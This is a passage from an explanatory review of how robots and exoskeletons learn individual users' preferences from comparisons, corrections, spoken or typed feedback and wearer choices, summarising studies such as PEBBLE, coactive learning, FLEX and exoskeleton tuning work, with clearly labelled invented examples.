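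Even when a script answered the questions, choosing which ones to ask didn't always help. In Hejna and Sadigh's tests, choosing questions by disagreement clearly beat choosing them at random on some tasks, particularly opening the drawer, but made no difference on others. PEBBLE reports that both of its selection rules helped a simulated four-legged robot learn to walk, but gave no extra gain on two simpler robots.

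These tests probably overstate the benefit of the selection rules, because a script can compare any two clips perfectly, however alike they look. Suppose a chosen pair teaches the robot twice as much as a random one when the person can answer it, but people can answer only 40 per cent of chosen pairs and 90 per cent of random ones. If an answered random pair counts as one unit of learning, the robot learns an average of 0.8 units from each chosen pair shown and 0.9 from each random one. These numbers are invented, and the real ones will vary by task. A guess is worse than a skip because it can add a wrong label to the data.

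*SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) chooses pairs that are meant to be easy for people to compare. It starts with random pairs, keeps the 30 per cent in which the gripper moves around most, and from those picks the pairs whose main directions of movement differ most. It also encourages the arm to explore positions that appear in preferred clips but that it has rarely visited. On six simulated tasks, the best version succeeded 97 per cent of the time, against 70 per cent for the best competing method. Based on two of the tasks, Ni and colleagues claim that their method needs at most a quarter as many answers as the others. On one of these, turning a door lock, it reached nearly 100 per cent success with 250 answers, while the other methods needed 1,000 or more.

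But a script answered all of these questions, so the study doesn't show that people find the pairs easier. Pairs with plenty of varied movement were useful even when a script answered, perhaps because they are more relevant to the task. The policies also worked best on a real arm, with success rates from 60 per cent for closing a box to 100 per cent for closing a door. I'd expect trouble with preferences about small differences. Two routes past the vase might run in the same direction 5 cm apart, and a rule that looks for different directions would tend to leave that pair out.

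### Starting from a rough reward

Another way to save answers is to write down what is already obvious and use comparisons only for the rest. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, split the reward into two parts:

*R*(*x*, *u*) = *R*₀(*x*, *u*) + *C*(*x*, *u*)

*R*₀ is a rough reward that stays fixed, and *C* is a correction that the computer learns from comparisons. For the cup robot, *R*₀ might reward getting cups to the dishwasher, and *C* would add the household's concern for the vase. The rough reward can be a simple handwritten rule, code from a language model, or a reward learned from demonstrations.

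The rough reward doesn't have to be very good. When Cao and colleagues reversed its sign, so that it rewarded the wrong movements, the method still succeeded every time on one simulated task, though on another it learned more slowly than PEBBLE. This tolerance matters because rewards that look sensible can be badly wrong. Under a reward that GPT-5 wrote for a simulated walker, a robot could collect half of the available points by standing still at the right height.

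Five volunteers tested the method by teaching a simulated arm to open a window. They answered 20 questions every 10,000 actions, up to a total of 400, and the arm learned faster and succeeded more often than with PEBBLE. However, the screen showed each clip's score under the task's true reward, which a home robot's owner wouldn't have. Cao and colleagues say that the score was only a reference for close calls, and that in comparisons like one they illustrate, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower score. That suggests people didn't follow the score blindly. But the volunteers were told to avoid ties, so the score could easily have decided the hardest pairs. Every volunteer saw the scores, so there is no way to tell how much they helped.

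Wrong answers remain a serious problem for this kind of learning. On a button-pressing task, Cao and colleagues had a script flip 10 per cent of its labels at random. Success with an existing method fell to 16 per cent, while their own method, with a rough handwritten reward, stayed at 99 per cent. With 15 per cent of labels wrong, theirs fell to 46 per cent. Hejna and Sadigh's reaching task tolerated more errors than that, so it would be unwise to assume that any one error rate is safe for people in general. As in the other two studies, artificial labels trained the policies that ran on a real arm.

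The budgets in these studies compare as follows. The tasks differ, so the table isn't a ranking.

| Study and simulated task | Answers | Time at 5 seconds each | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PEBBLE*, opening a drawer (Hejna and Sadigh's figure) | 25,000 | 35 hours | Script |
| Hejna and Sadigh, opening a drawer | 1,000 | 1 hour 23 minutes | Script |
| Hejna and Sadigh, closing a door | 100 | 8 minutes | One expert |
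| Ni and colleagues, turning a door lock | 250 | 21 minutes | Script |
| Cao and colleagues, opening a window | 400 | 33 minutes | Five volunteers |

### Letting an AI model answer

Much recent work removes people from most comparisons. In RL-VLM-F, a method from 2024, a vision-language model looks at pairs of camera images and picks the one that better fits a written description of the task. The rest of the loop stays the same. This makes tens of thousands of labels affordable, though not free, without anyone having to watch clips. *SPEAR* (2026) treats each question to the labelling model as a cost and allows for the model declining to answer. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) tests labels on whole groups as well as on pairs. A full ranking of five items implies ten pairwise comparisons, so one question can yield more labels.

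The labels are also noisy. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points to work from 2025 in which Luu and colleagues handled such labels by replacing the logarithmic penalty with the plain difference between the prediction and the label. When the reward model is 99 per cent sure of the correct choice and the label is wrong, the logarithmic penalty is 4.6, compared with 0.7 for a pair the model considers evenly matched. The plain difference is 0.99 compared with 0.5, so a single wrong label has much less influence.

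A person can still answer some of the questions. In *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026), a vision-language model supplies the first labels, and a more reliable judge answers selected questions. Those answers train the reward model and improve the vision-language model's later labels. *Robometer* (2026) pools comparisons of robot behaviour to build a reward model for many tasks.

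The main objection is that a vision-language model has no information about what this particular user wants. It can often see whether a drawer is open, which is the goal given in the written description. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* even makes the simulated arm transparent during training, so that the arm doesn't block the view and the labelling model focuses on whether the task is complete. That is sensible for teaching a robot to open drawers, but it prevents the model from judging how close the arm came to the vase.

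I think AI labels are the better choice for teaching general competence, since few owners would want to spend their time judging whether a drawer is open. The owner could then answer only the questions that no one else can settle. The owner could also add "keep well away from the vase" to the task description, and the model could take it into account in every label. That one sentence could replace a hundred comparisons, but this only works for preferences that the owner has thought to mention.

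## Correcting a robot by hand or in words

A comparison only shows which of two motions a person prefers, while a correction also shows what to change. The robot can therefore learn more from each correction, as long as it correctly infers why the person made it.

### Improving a motion slightly

In *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016) at Cornell University used coactive feedback, in which the robot proposes a motion and the person responds with one that only has to be slightly better, not the best. This is easier than giving a demonstration, because guiding an arm with seven joints through a whole motion means getting every joint right at every moment.

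Jain and colleagues used two robots with two arms each. Baxter did grocery checkout tasks, such as moving eggs or a knife, and PR2 did household chores, such as pouring water. People previewed each motion in a simulator and could improve it in two ways. They could go down a ranked list of alternatives and click the first one that was better than the robot's top choice, or they could move one point on the arm's path. On Baxter, they moved the point by holding the robot's wrist, which made the arm feel weightless. PR2 had no weightless mode, so its users dragged the point on a screen. People continued until they were satisfied.

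Five students who had no part in the research each taught Baxter ten tasks. On average, a task took 3.4 choices from the list, 2.1 corrections by hand and 5.5 minutes. Each choice or correction therefore took about a minute. A nudge itself takes only a second or so, but the total includes time spent previewing motions. The two people who taught PR2 needed a similar number of corrections, but Jain and colleagues didn't report how long the teaching took.

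The five students who taught the Baxter robot rated their own results 3.8 out of 5 on average. After about five corrections, people rated the robot's motions above those of a model trained on an expert's ratings. Two of the students rated other students' motions higher than their own, which suggests that much of what they taught was common sense about eggs and knives that a manufacturer could teach before delivery. In separate tests, robots that had already learned from similar tasks started out better on new ones, though untrained robots caught up after enough feedback.

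### How a correction changes the weights

The robot describes each motion by its features, which are measurable properties such as height above the table or distance from a person. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. After a correction, it updates the weights:

**new weights = old weights + features of the corrected motion − features of the original motion**

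Suppose the cup robot is about to carry a cup past its owner, who pushes the arm further away. The robot has two features, height and distance from the owner, both measured in tens of centimetres. In this invented example, height has a weight of 1 and distance has a weight of 0.

| Motion | Height | Distance from owner | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
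| Corrected | 3 | 6 | 3 | 18 |

The correction changed height by −1 and distance by +3, so the new weights are 0 and 3. The corrected motion now scores higher, and the robot will stay farther from the owner on other routes too. The push also reduced the weight on height to zero, although the owner may have lowered the arm by accident. Later corrections can restore that weight.

This update assumes that a correction improves the motion, but not that it is the best motion possible. Jain and colleagues compared it with a method that does assume the correction is best, on checkout motions that experts had rated. On a scale where 1 means the robot's top choice was always the best motion available, their update averaged 0.89 over 20 rounds of feedback and the other method averaged 0.45. A planner with handwritten preferences scored 0.57.

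They also proved a limit on how far the robot's motions can fall short of the best ones on average. If people's corrections are reliable enough, the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/(α√*T*), where *T* is the number of corrections and α is the share of the gap to the best motion that a typical correction closes. To get the same guarantee, someone whose corrections close a quarter of the gap needs to give four times as many as someone whose corrections close half. But they assumed that the person's preferences depend only on features the robot already has.

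### When a feature is missing

Suppose the owner wants the robot to keep away from the vase, but the robot has no feature for distance from the vase. In this room, pushing the arm away from the vase brings it closer to the owner, from 6 to 4 in the same units, and leaves its height unchanged. The update lowers the weight on distance from the owner from 3 to 1. The robot still prefers its old route, so the owner pushes again and the weight falls to −1. The robot now gives a motion a higher score the closer it comes to the owner. Both corrections were sensible, but the robot has learned nothing about the vase.

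*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) tested what happens when features are missing. In one experiment, ten simulated people taught a real arm with one demonstration and 19 corrections per task. When the arm's only feature was its distance from the goal, a coactive method treated every correction as information about the goal. It produced worse motions than Mehta and Losey's own method on two tasks, avoiding passing over a laptop and keeping a cup upright. On a third task, staying close to the table, the difference wasn't significant.

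In another experiment, more feedback sometimes made the robot worse. Each of 500 simulated people gave one demonstration and then answered ten preference comparisons. Their preferences depended on distance from a bowl, distance from a ball and height above the table. A method called DemPref, which also learns weights for a list of features, did better than Mehta and Losey's method when it had all three features. When it lacked one, its motions got worse as the answers came in, because it fit every answer using only the two features it had.

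Mehta and Losey's method uses a neural network to score the robot's positions directly, without needing a list of features. The network is trained to score a motion the person demonstrates above slightly distorted copies of it, and a corrected stretch of motion above the original. The computer then calculates the best motion without trial and error, so the robot can update after each input.

Fifteen people tried the method on a real robot arm, each teaching it one of three tasks with two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons. The whole process took about 10 minutes, compared with more than 15 minutes for two other methods that had to train a policy by trial and error. Participants thought the robot learned better with this method than with the three alternatives they tried, but they didn't find giving feedback significantly easier.

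A list of features helps a robot learn from few corrections if the list is complete, but can mislead the robot if it isn't. The owner can't be expected to know whether the list is complete.

### Asking about the right feature

A robot can also misjudge a feature that is on its list, because the person didn't demonstrate it clearly. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee and concentrates on keeping the cup upright. The cup passes a laptop at a different distance in each demonstration. The robot can't tell whether the distance doesn't matter or the person had too much to think about.

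One method looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. If a cup's tilt stays between 0 and 3 degrees while its distance from a laptop ranges from 5 to 60 centimetres (invented numbers), the person was probably controlling the tilt and neglecting the distance. How much variation counts as a lot differs between features, so the method first simulates people who care about each feature and people who don't, and records how much the feature varies in each case. It then finds which set of neglected features best explains the real demonstrations. A language model helps by ruling out features that few people would care about.

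The robot then explains which feature it is unsure how to handle, such as the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. Training uses the new demonstrations mainly to learn about that feature and relies on the earlier ones for the rest. In simulation, the robot started with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features. It generally needed fewer extra demonstrations to learn the right reward than when it asked about features at random.

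Twelve people then tried it with a real arm. Each gave three demonstrations for each of two neglected features, under three conditions: the robot only asked for a demonstration, first showed how it would currently do the task, or named the feature. Naming the feature improved the robot's reward by an average of 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other two conditions lowered it by 0.018 and 0.016. However, only the naming condition used the special weighting of the new demonstrations. When Merker and colleagues applied the same weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant.

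In the study, having the robot name the feature did not significantly reduce people's effort. Demonstrations took an average of 16.6 seconds when the robot named the feature, 17.3 when it simply asked and 14.6 when it showed its motion. Workload scores were 25.6, 28.1 and 28.3 out of 100, respectively. Merker and colleagues expect the main benefit to be fewer demonstrations, but the study couldn't show this because everyone had to give the same number. It also didn't test whether the robot could find the neglected feature in real people's demonstrations, because the experimenters always gave it the right one.

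Naming a feature doesn't always make the question clear. Some participants responded to the robot's uncertainty about the laptop by keeping as far from the laptop as possible, while others came closer than before to show a safe working distance. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could first ask whether the feature matters at all. A yes-or-no answer would take a few seconds, while three demonstrations take about 50 seconds. However, the robot can't ask about a feature that isn't on its list, as may be the case with the vase.

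### What "slower" tells a reward model

A person who says "further from the vase" names the feature, so the robot doesn't have to guess it from a push. Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, use such phrases to train a reward model. They collect pairs of recorded motions with sentences that describe the difference, such as "move closer to the cube". Neural networks learn to turn each motion into a list of numbers φ and each sentence into a list ψ, so that adding ψ to the first motion's φ moves it towards the second motion's φ.

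When a user comments on a motion, the computer adds the comment's numbers, ψ, to the motion's numbers, φ. The sum represents an imaginary improved motion, and the computer treats the comment as if the user had compared the two motions and preferred the improved one. It then trains the reward model *R* with the Bradley-Terry formula as before, using *R*(φ + ψ) as the improved motion's total and *R*(φ) as the original's.

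A reward model can learn from the comment "slower" that a slower version of the motion would be better, but not how much slower, or how much speed matters compared with, say, spilling the coffee. Yang and colleagues infer some of this from the person's choice of comment by also training the reward model to score the slower motion above ones improved in other ways, such as by keeping further from the stove. In simulation, learning from both the comment and the choice worked better than learning from either alone.

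Ten people used the method to teach a small robot arm to take a spoon off a wall without passing over a pan. They gave 20 typed comments and, separately, 20 preference comparisons. Each comment took 11.3 per cent less time than a comparison, including typing, and people rated the method 23.9 per cent higher on average when using comments. Nine people found comments time-efficient, but only one found comparisons time-efficient. However, eight found comparisons convenient, while six found comments convenient.

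People rated the robot's motion lower after ten comments than after five. This could be chance in such a small group, or, as Yang and colleagues suggest, people may have been more lenient early on. The method also requires recording motions in advance. The researchers recorded 321 in this one toy kitchen, and the robot could only understand comments about objects in those recordings. In two simulated settings, the networks matched a sentence to the wrong direction of change in 15 and 17 per cent of test cases.

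### Letting a language model edit the list

Large language models already associate laptops with spills and vases with breaking, so they can add a missing feature without new recordings. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a system called FLEX that edits a robot's list of features in response to a sentence such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" The language model can make three kinds of change:

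1. It adds a missing feature, here the distance from the laptop, and writes the code to measure it.
2. It broadens a feature that is too narrow, for example from the laptop to all electronics.
3. It removes features that no longer seem relevant, such as the distance from a bowl.

One test gave each method one sentence and some simulated demonstrations in small simulated grids. An earlier method that can only add features scored a perfect 1.00 when a feature was missing, but 0.59 when an existing feature was too narrow. FLEX did consistently better than the alternatives across the experiments, which also included a simulated arm and a study in which people gave their own wording and demonstrations on a real robot.

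One sentence can therefore fix the list, but FLEX still needs demonstrations to learn how much each feature matters. The language model can also misinterpret the owner's request. It might turn a request to keep away from the grandmother's vase into a rule about every vase in the house, and the robot would take long detours around a plastic one. Removing features is riskier. If the owner talks only about the vase, the model might remove distance from people as irrelevant, so the manufacturer should lock that feature as well as the speed limit.

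A correction saves more time if it also helps with later tasks. In *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026), the robot checks each step of its work and asks for help only when a check fails. It stores an answer such as "grasp the cup from the top" in a skill file for reuse. In the user study, participants teach the robot to place a cup on a table and then a box on a shelf. The study measures whether corrections from the first task reduce the work on the second.

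People can also correct a robot by hand and in words at the same time. Participants in *QuickLAP* (2025) corrected a simulated arm or car with a hand controller or steering wheel while explaining why out loud. A push shows roughly how far to move, and the explanation gives the purpose of the move. If the cup robot's owner had said "mind the vase" while pushing the arm, a robot that understood the words would have had no reason to conclude that it should come closer to the owner.

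## Exoskeletons tuned to the person who wears them

Every piece of feedback on a powered exoskeleton takes physical effort, because the wearer has to walk with a setting before judging it. By comparison, people can judge a clip of a robot arm, or nudge the arm, in a few seconds.

Most of the studies below use an ankle exoskeleton, whose motor helps the foot push off the ground. Four settings usually define this help: how hard the motor pushes at its peak, when in the stride the peak comes, how quickly the push builds and how quickly it fades. The best settings differ from person to person, and experts can't easily guess them. According to the University of Michigan's *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings* (2022), height and weight, which experts commonly use for tuning, had no effect on the settings people preferred.

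### Tuning by energy use

The standard way to find good values is human-in-the-loop optimization, in which a computer changes the settings while a person walks and keeps what works. Zhang, Fiers and colleagues published an influential version in *Science* in 2017, which Kulick (2017), in *Carnegie Mellon Develops Landmark Achievement in Walking Technology*, describes for a general audience. With four numbers to tune, the procedure now usually goes like this:

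1. The computer picks eight settings scattered around its current best guess.
2. The wearer walks on a treadmill with each setting for two minutes, wearing a mask that measures oxygen and carbon dioxide. The computer estimates from these how much energy the wearer is using.
3. The computer ranks the eight settings by energy use.
4. It moves its best guess towards the settings that ranked highest, decides how widely to scatter the next eight, and starts again.

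If the four best settings had peak pushes of 30, 34, 36 and 40 newton metres (the unit of turning force) and the computer weighted them equally, its next estimate would be their average, 35. As its uncertainty shrinks, the computer tries settings that are closer together.

One round of tuning takes 16 minutes of walking. Most of that time is spent waiting, because breathing responds slowly to changes in how hard the muscles are working. Zhang and colleagues reported that an optimized exoskeleton on one ankle reduced the energy used in walking by 24 per cent on average, compared with wearing the same exoskeleton with no torque applied. The figure therefore doesn't account for the effort of carrying the device.

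Slade, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022), in *Personalizing exoskeleton assistance while walking in the real world*, tuned exoskeletons without the mask. They trained a simple model to estimate from ankle movement which of two settings let the wearer use less energy. The computer compared every pair of settings in a round, added up each setting's estimated chances of being the better one, and ranked the settings by their totals. Ankle movement settles within a few steps, so each setting needed only 30 seconds on a treadmill. Tuning took 32 minutes, a quarter of the time it took with the mask, and the resulting settings saved about as much energy.

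Ten people then wore a portable version outdoors. The computer needed data from 44 steps in a row to evaluate a setting, and ordinary short walks were long enough to provide it. After an hour of these walks, the tuned exoskeleton let people walk 9 per cent faster than in normal shoes and use 17 per cent less energy over the same distance. These gains were roughly twice those from a generic setting, although that setting came from treadmill tests and may have suited outdoor walking less well. Six of the ten said they would choose the exoskeleton over normal shoes if they walked the course again.

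The wearers didn't have to answer any questions, so this is about as undemanding as feedback can be. But the hour leaves out a lot of earlier walking. Slade and colleagues trained their model on about 3,600 two-minute laboratory trials with ten people, or about 120 hours of walking. Every wearer had also practiced with powered ankle exoskeletons for at least eight hours. A manufacturer could use the same 120 hours of data for all its customers, but each customer would have to put in the practice.

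Using muscle signals also shortens measurement. In *Reducing the muscle activity of walking using a portable hip exoskeleton*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) used them to cut each measurement from about 120 seconds to 25. At that rate, 64 settings would take 27 minutes instead of 128.

### Letting the wearer choose

Wearers may not care about energy use, even though it is convenient to optimize. In the University of Michigan's *Choosing exoskeleton settings like a Pandora radio station* (2023), Elliott Rouse, who leads the research, says that people barely notice changes in their own metabolic rate. They do notice whether a push feels comfortable, well timed or unsteady.

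In *The role of user preference in the customized control of robotic exoskeletons*, Ingraham, Remy and Rouse (2022) let people tune ankle exoskeletons themselves. Walkers chose settings by touching points on a blank grid. One direction changed the strength of the push and the other its timing, but walkers weren't told which was which. First-time users confirmed their favourite setting in an average of 1 minute 45 seconds. But according to the University of Michigan's later account, people first spent a couple of hours discovering what was comfortable.

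In the 2023 study, researchers tried to shorten that search and tune all four numbers. A neural network trained on the earlier users' choices generated a setting, and the wearer compared it with their current favourite. They kept the one they preferred for the next comparison, so each comparison needed only one new setting. Fourteen people made 50 choices each, and most had settled on a favourite by the 45th. They then preferred that favourite to randomly generated settings about nine times out of ten. Random settings are fairly easy to beat, so a comparison with a good generic setting would better show whether 45 choices are worth making.

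Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) returned to self-tuning in *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, this time with a hip exoskeleton and four timings. Eleven healthy people with no exoskeleton experience adjusted the timings with a thumbstick until they were satisfied, which took 10.9 minutes on average and at most 16.2. They spent about 19 seconds on each setting, whereas a breath measurement takes two minutes.

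Walking with the chosen settings took 16.6 per cent less energy than walking with the exoskeleton applying no torque. Schäfer and colleagues estimate that the saving would be 13.1 per cent compared with not wearing it. People chose very different timings, but moving any one timing by up to 8 per cent of a stride made no significant difference to the energy saved. A wearer who mainly wants to save energy probably doesn't need to tune the exoskeleton very precisely.

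Most people also walk at more than one speed, and a favourite setting at one speed may feel wrong at another. In *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, Baek, Park and Kim (2026) use answers given at one speed to help predict preferences at similar speeds. For each wearer they learn one function *f*(*x*, *c*), where *x* is the setting and *c* the walking condition. They assume that *f* changes smoothly with both. They tested this on ankle and elbow data from nine healthy adults. For the ankle, five trials per speed gave predictions as good as about eight trials did when the computer treated each speed separately. At five speeds, that would mean 25 trials instead of about 40.

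The saving was smaller for the elbow, at about 17 per cent. Baek and colleagues calculated both figures from data they had already collected, without tuning anyone's device live. In simulations where preferences changed abruptly between conditions, sharing the answers made the predictions worse.

Asking wearers what they prefer is now an established technique. *Recursive Self-Improvement of Exoskeleton Assistance Policies through Human-in-the-Loop Feedback* (2026) notes that using subjective feedback, alone or combined with measurements, isn't enough to make a method new. The harder problem is learning more from each answer. One option is to learn from other wearers first, as the Michigan group did. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026) instead relies on the wearer's own answers, noting that collecting data from other people takes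 substantial resources.

### Learning why a wearer prefers a setting

As with clips of a robot arm, a wearer's choice between two settings doesn't reveal the reason for it. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, try to learn the reason by splitting the problem into two maps:

**settings → bodily outcomes → value to this wearer**

The first map predicts how a setting will affect the wearer's body, such as how much energy they will use. The second predicts how much the wearer will like those outcomes. After each walk, the computer measures the outcomes, and the wearer says whether they preferred this setting or the previous one. The measurements train the first map, and the answer trains the second, using the same kind of probability formula as the robot-arm comparisons.

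The first map reduces the number of trials needed because the computer can use it to predict the outcomes of settings that the wearer has never tried. In an invented example, a gentle push saves 10 per cent of a wearer's energy and makes them sway by 1 centimetre, while a strong push saves 20 per cent and makes them sway by 4 centimetres. The computer estimates from the wearer's answers that each centimetre of sway cancels out 4 points of energy saving. The gentle push is then worth 10 − 4 = 6, and the strong one 20 − 16 = 4. If the first map predicts that a medium push would save 16 per cent with 2 centimetres of sway, that push is worth 16 − 8 = 8, the highest of the three, so the computer can recommend it before the wearer has tried it.

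It can also use the first map to choose better questions. For each candidate setting, the computer predicts the likely outcomes and answers, works out how both maps would change, and calculates:

**score = uncertainty now − expected uncertainty after trying this setting**

It measures the uncertainty over untried settings that it can't yet rank above or below the current one in the wearer's preference. A trial can therefore be worthwhile because it reveals something about either the wearer's taste or their body, if what it reveals about their body will make later questions more useful.

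Park and Collins tested the method only in simulation. They generated 30 artificial wearers, each with eight bodily outcomes, and counted how many comparisons the computer needed to predict a wearer's choices with 10 per cent error. They assumed two minutes of walking per comparison.

| How the computer chose settings | Comparisons needed | Walking time |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 958 | 32 hours |
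| By expected information about the wearer's taste | 563 | 19 hours |
| By the new score | 413 | 14 hours |

Saving 18 hours of walking is a large improvement, but the remaining 14 hours are still too many to ask of someone tuning an exoskeleton. The total is so high partly because the test included many pairs of settings that the wearer valued almost equally. When Park and Collins left out the closest pairs, about 50 comparisons were enough, or 100 minutes of walking. That figure is probably more useful, since wearers gain little when a computer distinguishes between settings they can hardly tell apart.

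After 1,000 comparisons, the new score did about as well as the second method in the table when every setting was available. It did better when Park and Collins restricted four of the eight control settings, as different hardware or a safety limit might. The computer could then look for the best remaining setting without the wearer having to walk again. This ability to reuse what it has learned may be the main advantage of having two maps.

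The method depends on measuring the right outcomes. In the simulations, leaving out an outcome the wearer cared about sharply increased errors, while including an irrelevant one did only modest harm. Unmeasured hip soreness would mislead the computer just as the missing vase feature misled the cup robot.

### The wearer changes too

People get better at walking with an exoskeleton, so the best settings can change while a computer is tuning it. In *How adaptation, training, and customization contribute to benefits from exoskeleton assistance*, Poggensee and Collins (2021) followed 15 beginners through nearly ten hours of training over several days. On the first day, a generic setting saved them an average of 10 per cent of their energy compared with an exoskeleton applying no torque. By the end, in the group whose settings the computer kept improving from day to day, the generic setting saved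 31 per cent and the customized one 39 per cent. Practice therefore accounted for about half of the total benefit and customization for about a quarter.

The beginners needed about 109 minutes of walking to get used to the generic setting. For customized settings the estimate was 330 minutes, though the middle half of the estimates ranged widely, from 184 to 557. Park and Collins cite the 330 minutes as the time the wearer and the device take to settle. But Poggensee and Collins, who ran the original study, suspect that energy use levelled off because the computer was trying a narrower range of settings by then, and that the wearers had not finished adapting. The best peak push was still rising when the study ended, and their model projected that it would take 1,908 minutes, or nearly 32 hours, to settle.

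Preferences also change with experience. Many of these beginners disliked the assistance at first and found the generic push too strong, but were more comfortable with it by the end. First-time users in the 2022 Michigan study also came to prefer stronger assistance during the experiment, and experienced users preferred much stronger assistance than the first-time users did. The setting a beginner prefers is therefore likely to be too weak for them a few weeks later.

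Park and Collins account for some of this. Their simulated wearers adapt gradually and are 95 per cent adapted after 200 comparisons, or 400 minutes. Under the same assumptions, a wearer who stops after 50 comparisons is only about halfway through adapting. The computer gives recent walks more weight when it updates the first map, so the way the wearer's body used to respond affects the map less.

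The second map has no such allowance, because the method assumes that what the wearer values stays the same. That assumption holds for someone who always wanted to feel steady and can now stay steady with a stronger push, but not for someone who cared about steadiness as a beginner and now cares more about speed. In that case, old answers would keep biasing the settings towards what the wearer used to want.

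All this favours quick, rough tuning that the wearer can repeat, rather than one long session at the start. Five 11-minute self-tuning sessions spread over the first few months would take less walking than 50 two-minute comparisons in the first week, and the last session would reflect the wearer's preferences after practice.

### People who can't walk for long

Nearly all the figures so far come from healthy adults, but many of the people who might benefit most from an exoskeleton tire quickly. Xu and colleagues warn that disabled people may not be able to endure hours of tuning. In *Optimizing exoskeleton assistance to improve walking speed and energy economy* (Lakmazaheri, Song and colleagues, 2024), the participants were 65 or older, yet training and tuning took four hours, with a new setting every two minutes.

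The table shows how long each procedure would take someone who can manage ten minutes of walking a day (an invented figure).

| Purpose of the walking | Minutes | Days at 10 minutes a day |
|---|---|---|
| Self-tuning a hip exoskeleton (Schäfer and colleagues) | 11 | 1 |
| Tuning from ankle movement on a treadmill (Slade and colleagues) | 32 | 3 |
| 50 comparisons in simulation (Park and Collins) | 100 | 10 |
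| Getting used to a generic setting (Poggensee and Collins) | 109 | 11 |
| Tuning from breath measurements (Slade and colleagues) | 128 | 13 |
| Training and tuning for older adults (Lakmazaheri and colleagues) | 240 | 24 |
| 413 comparisons in simulation (Park and Collins) | 826 | 83 |

Patients may well need longer. Poggensee and Collins note that neurological disease often impairs people's ability to learn new movements, so these patients would need more practice or better-targeted training. A patient's walking can also change from month to month as they recover or decline, so a procedure that takes 83 days might never catch up.

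Self-tuning looks the most promising for saving time, but the wearer has to operate a control, concentrate on small differences and keep their balance all at once. Someone recovering from a stroke may find that much harder than Schäfer and colleagues' healthy volunteers did. Tuning from ankle movement avoids these demands, but a model trained on healthy walkers could be inaccurate for a very different gait. Slade and colleagues expect that extending their approach to people with mobility impairments would require new laboratory data. The survey *Embodied Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance* (2026) lists one study that optimized assistance for drop foot, a condition that makes it hard to lift the front of the foot.

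### Controllers that need no tuning

The alternative is to do the trial and error in simulation. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Experiment-free exoskeleton assistance via learning in simulation*, trained a hip exoskeleton's controller together with a simulated human body. The controller worked on real people without tuning and reduced their energy use by 24.3 per cent when walking, 13.1 per cent when running and 15.4 per cent when climbing stairs.

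These are impressive results for no tuning time, and they fit what Poggensee and Collins found. If a generic setting gives a practised wearer about three-quarters of the possible energy saving, many people will reasonably decide that the last quarter isn't worth hours on a treadmill. Poggensee and Collins suggest that manufacturers may prefer a generic setting, at least for customers with similar bodies.

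But simulation can't measure whether a setting feels safe or pleasant. Schäfer and colleagues asked people how much they felt in control of their own walking. The average score fell from 0.80 out of 1 with no torque to 0.49 with assistance, even though everyone had chosen their own settings. Training a controller only to save energy does nothing to discourage that loss of control, and some wearers might give up part of the energy saving to feel more in control.

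Simulation is also least reliable for unusual bodies. *A Gait-Conditioned Human-in-the-Loop Optimization Framework Based on Gait–Assistance–Response Relationship Model* (2026) stresses that the same assistance can have different effects depending on the person and the way they walk. A controller that suits a typical healthy adult may not help someone who drags one leg. Personalized simulation, the approach used in *Optimizing hip exoskeleton assistance pattern based on machine learning and simulation algorithms*, is one possible remedy. Even without tuning, a beginner still needs practice to learn to walk with the controller's assistance.

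A simulation could be more useful as a starting point. It could supply a rough version of Park and Collins's first map. The device would then correct that map from the wearer's own steps, much as Slade and colleagues' exoskeleton learned during ordinary walks. The wearer would only have to answer questions about what they value, and could put off most of those until they were used to the device.

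## Robot-assisted feeding and the cost of being asked

Someone wearing an exoskeleton can usually put off a question until the end of a walk, but someone eating with a robot's help may have to answer before the next bite, while chewing, talking or watching television. Many of these users have severe motor impairments that prevent them from taking over the arm or nudging it, so answering questions is one of the few ways they can teach the robot.

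### Ask or act

A raw carrot needs a hard push with the fork's tines across its length, while a banana slice is so soft that the fork has to go in at an angle. In *To Ask or Not To Ask*, Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024) built a robot that either chooses how to pick up each piece of food or asks the person it is feeding. It can skewer a piece in six ways, combining three tilts of the fork with two rotations. It uses past attempts to estimate each method's chance of success and how uncertain that estimate is. If it asks, the user names the best of the six and the robot uses it.

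Asking makes sense when the expected gain is greater than the cost:

**chance of success with the user's answer − chance of success without it > cost of asking**

The robot can't calculate the gain exactly, because it doesn't know what the user will answer. Banerjee and colleagues use a worst-case gap instead, *G*, which is an optimistic estimate for the second-best action minus a pessimistic estimate for the best one. The robot asks if

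*G* > *w* × *W*

where *W* is the predicted workload of the question for the user, and *w* sets how heavily workload counts against a failed attempt.

In an invented example, the robot estimates that a tilted fork picks up banana 60 per cent of the time and a vertical fork 50 per cent, each give or take 20 percentage points. The vertical fork's optimistic estimate is 70 per cent and the tilted fork's pessimistic estimate is 40 per cent, so *G* is 0.3. If *W* is 0.4 and *w* is 0.5, the penalty for asking is 0.2, which is less than *G*, so the robot asks. If the user is absorbed in a film and *W* rises to 0.7, the penalty rises to 0.35, which is more than *G*, so the robot tries the tilted fork without asking.

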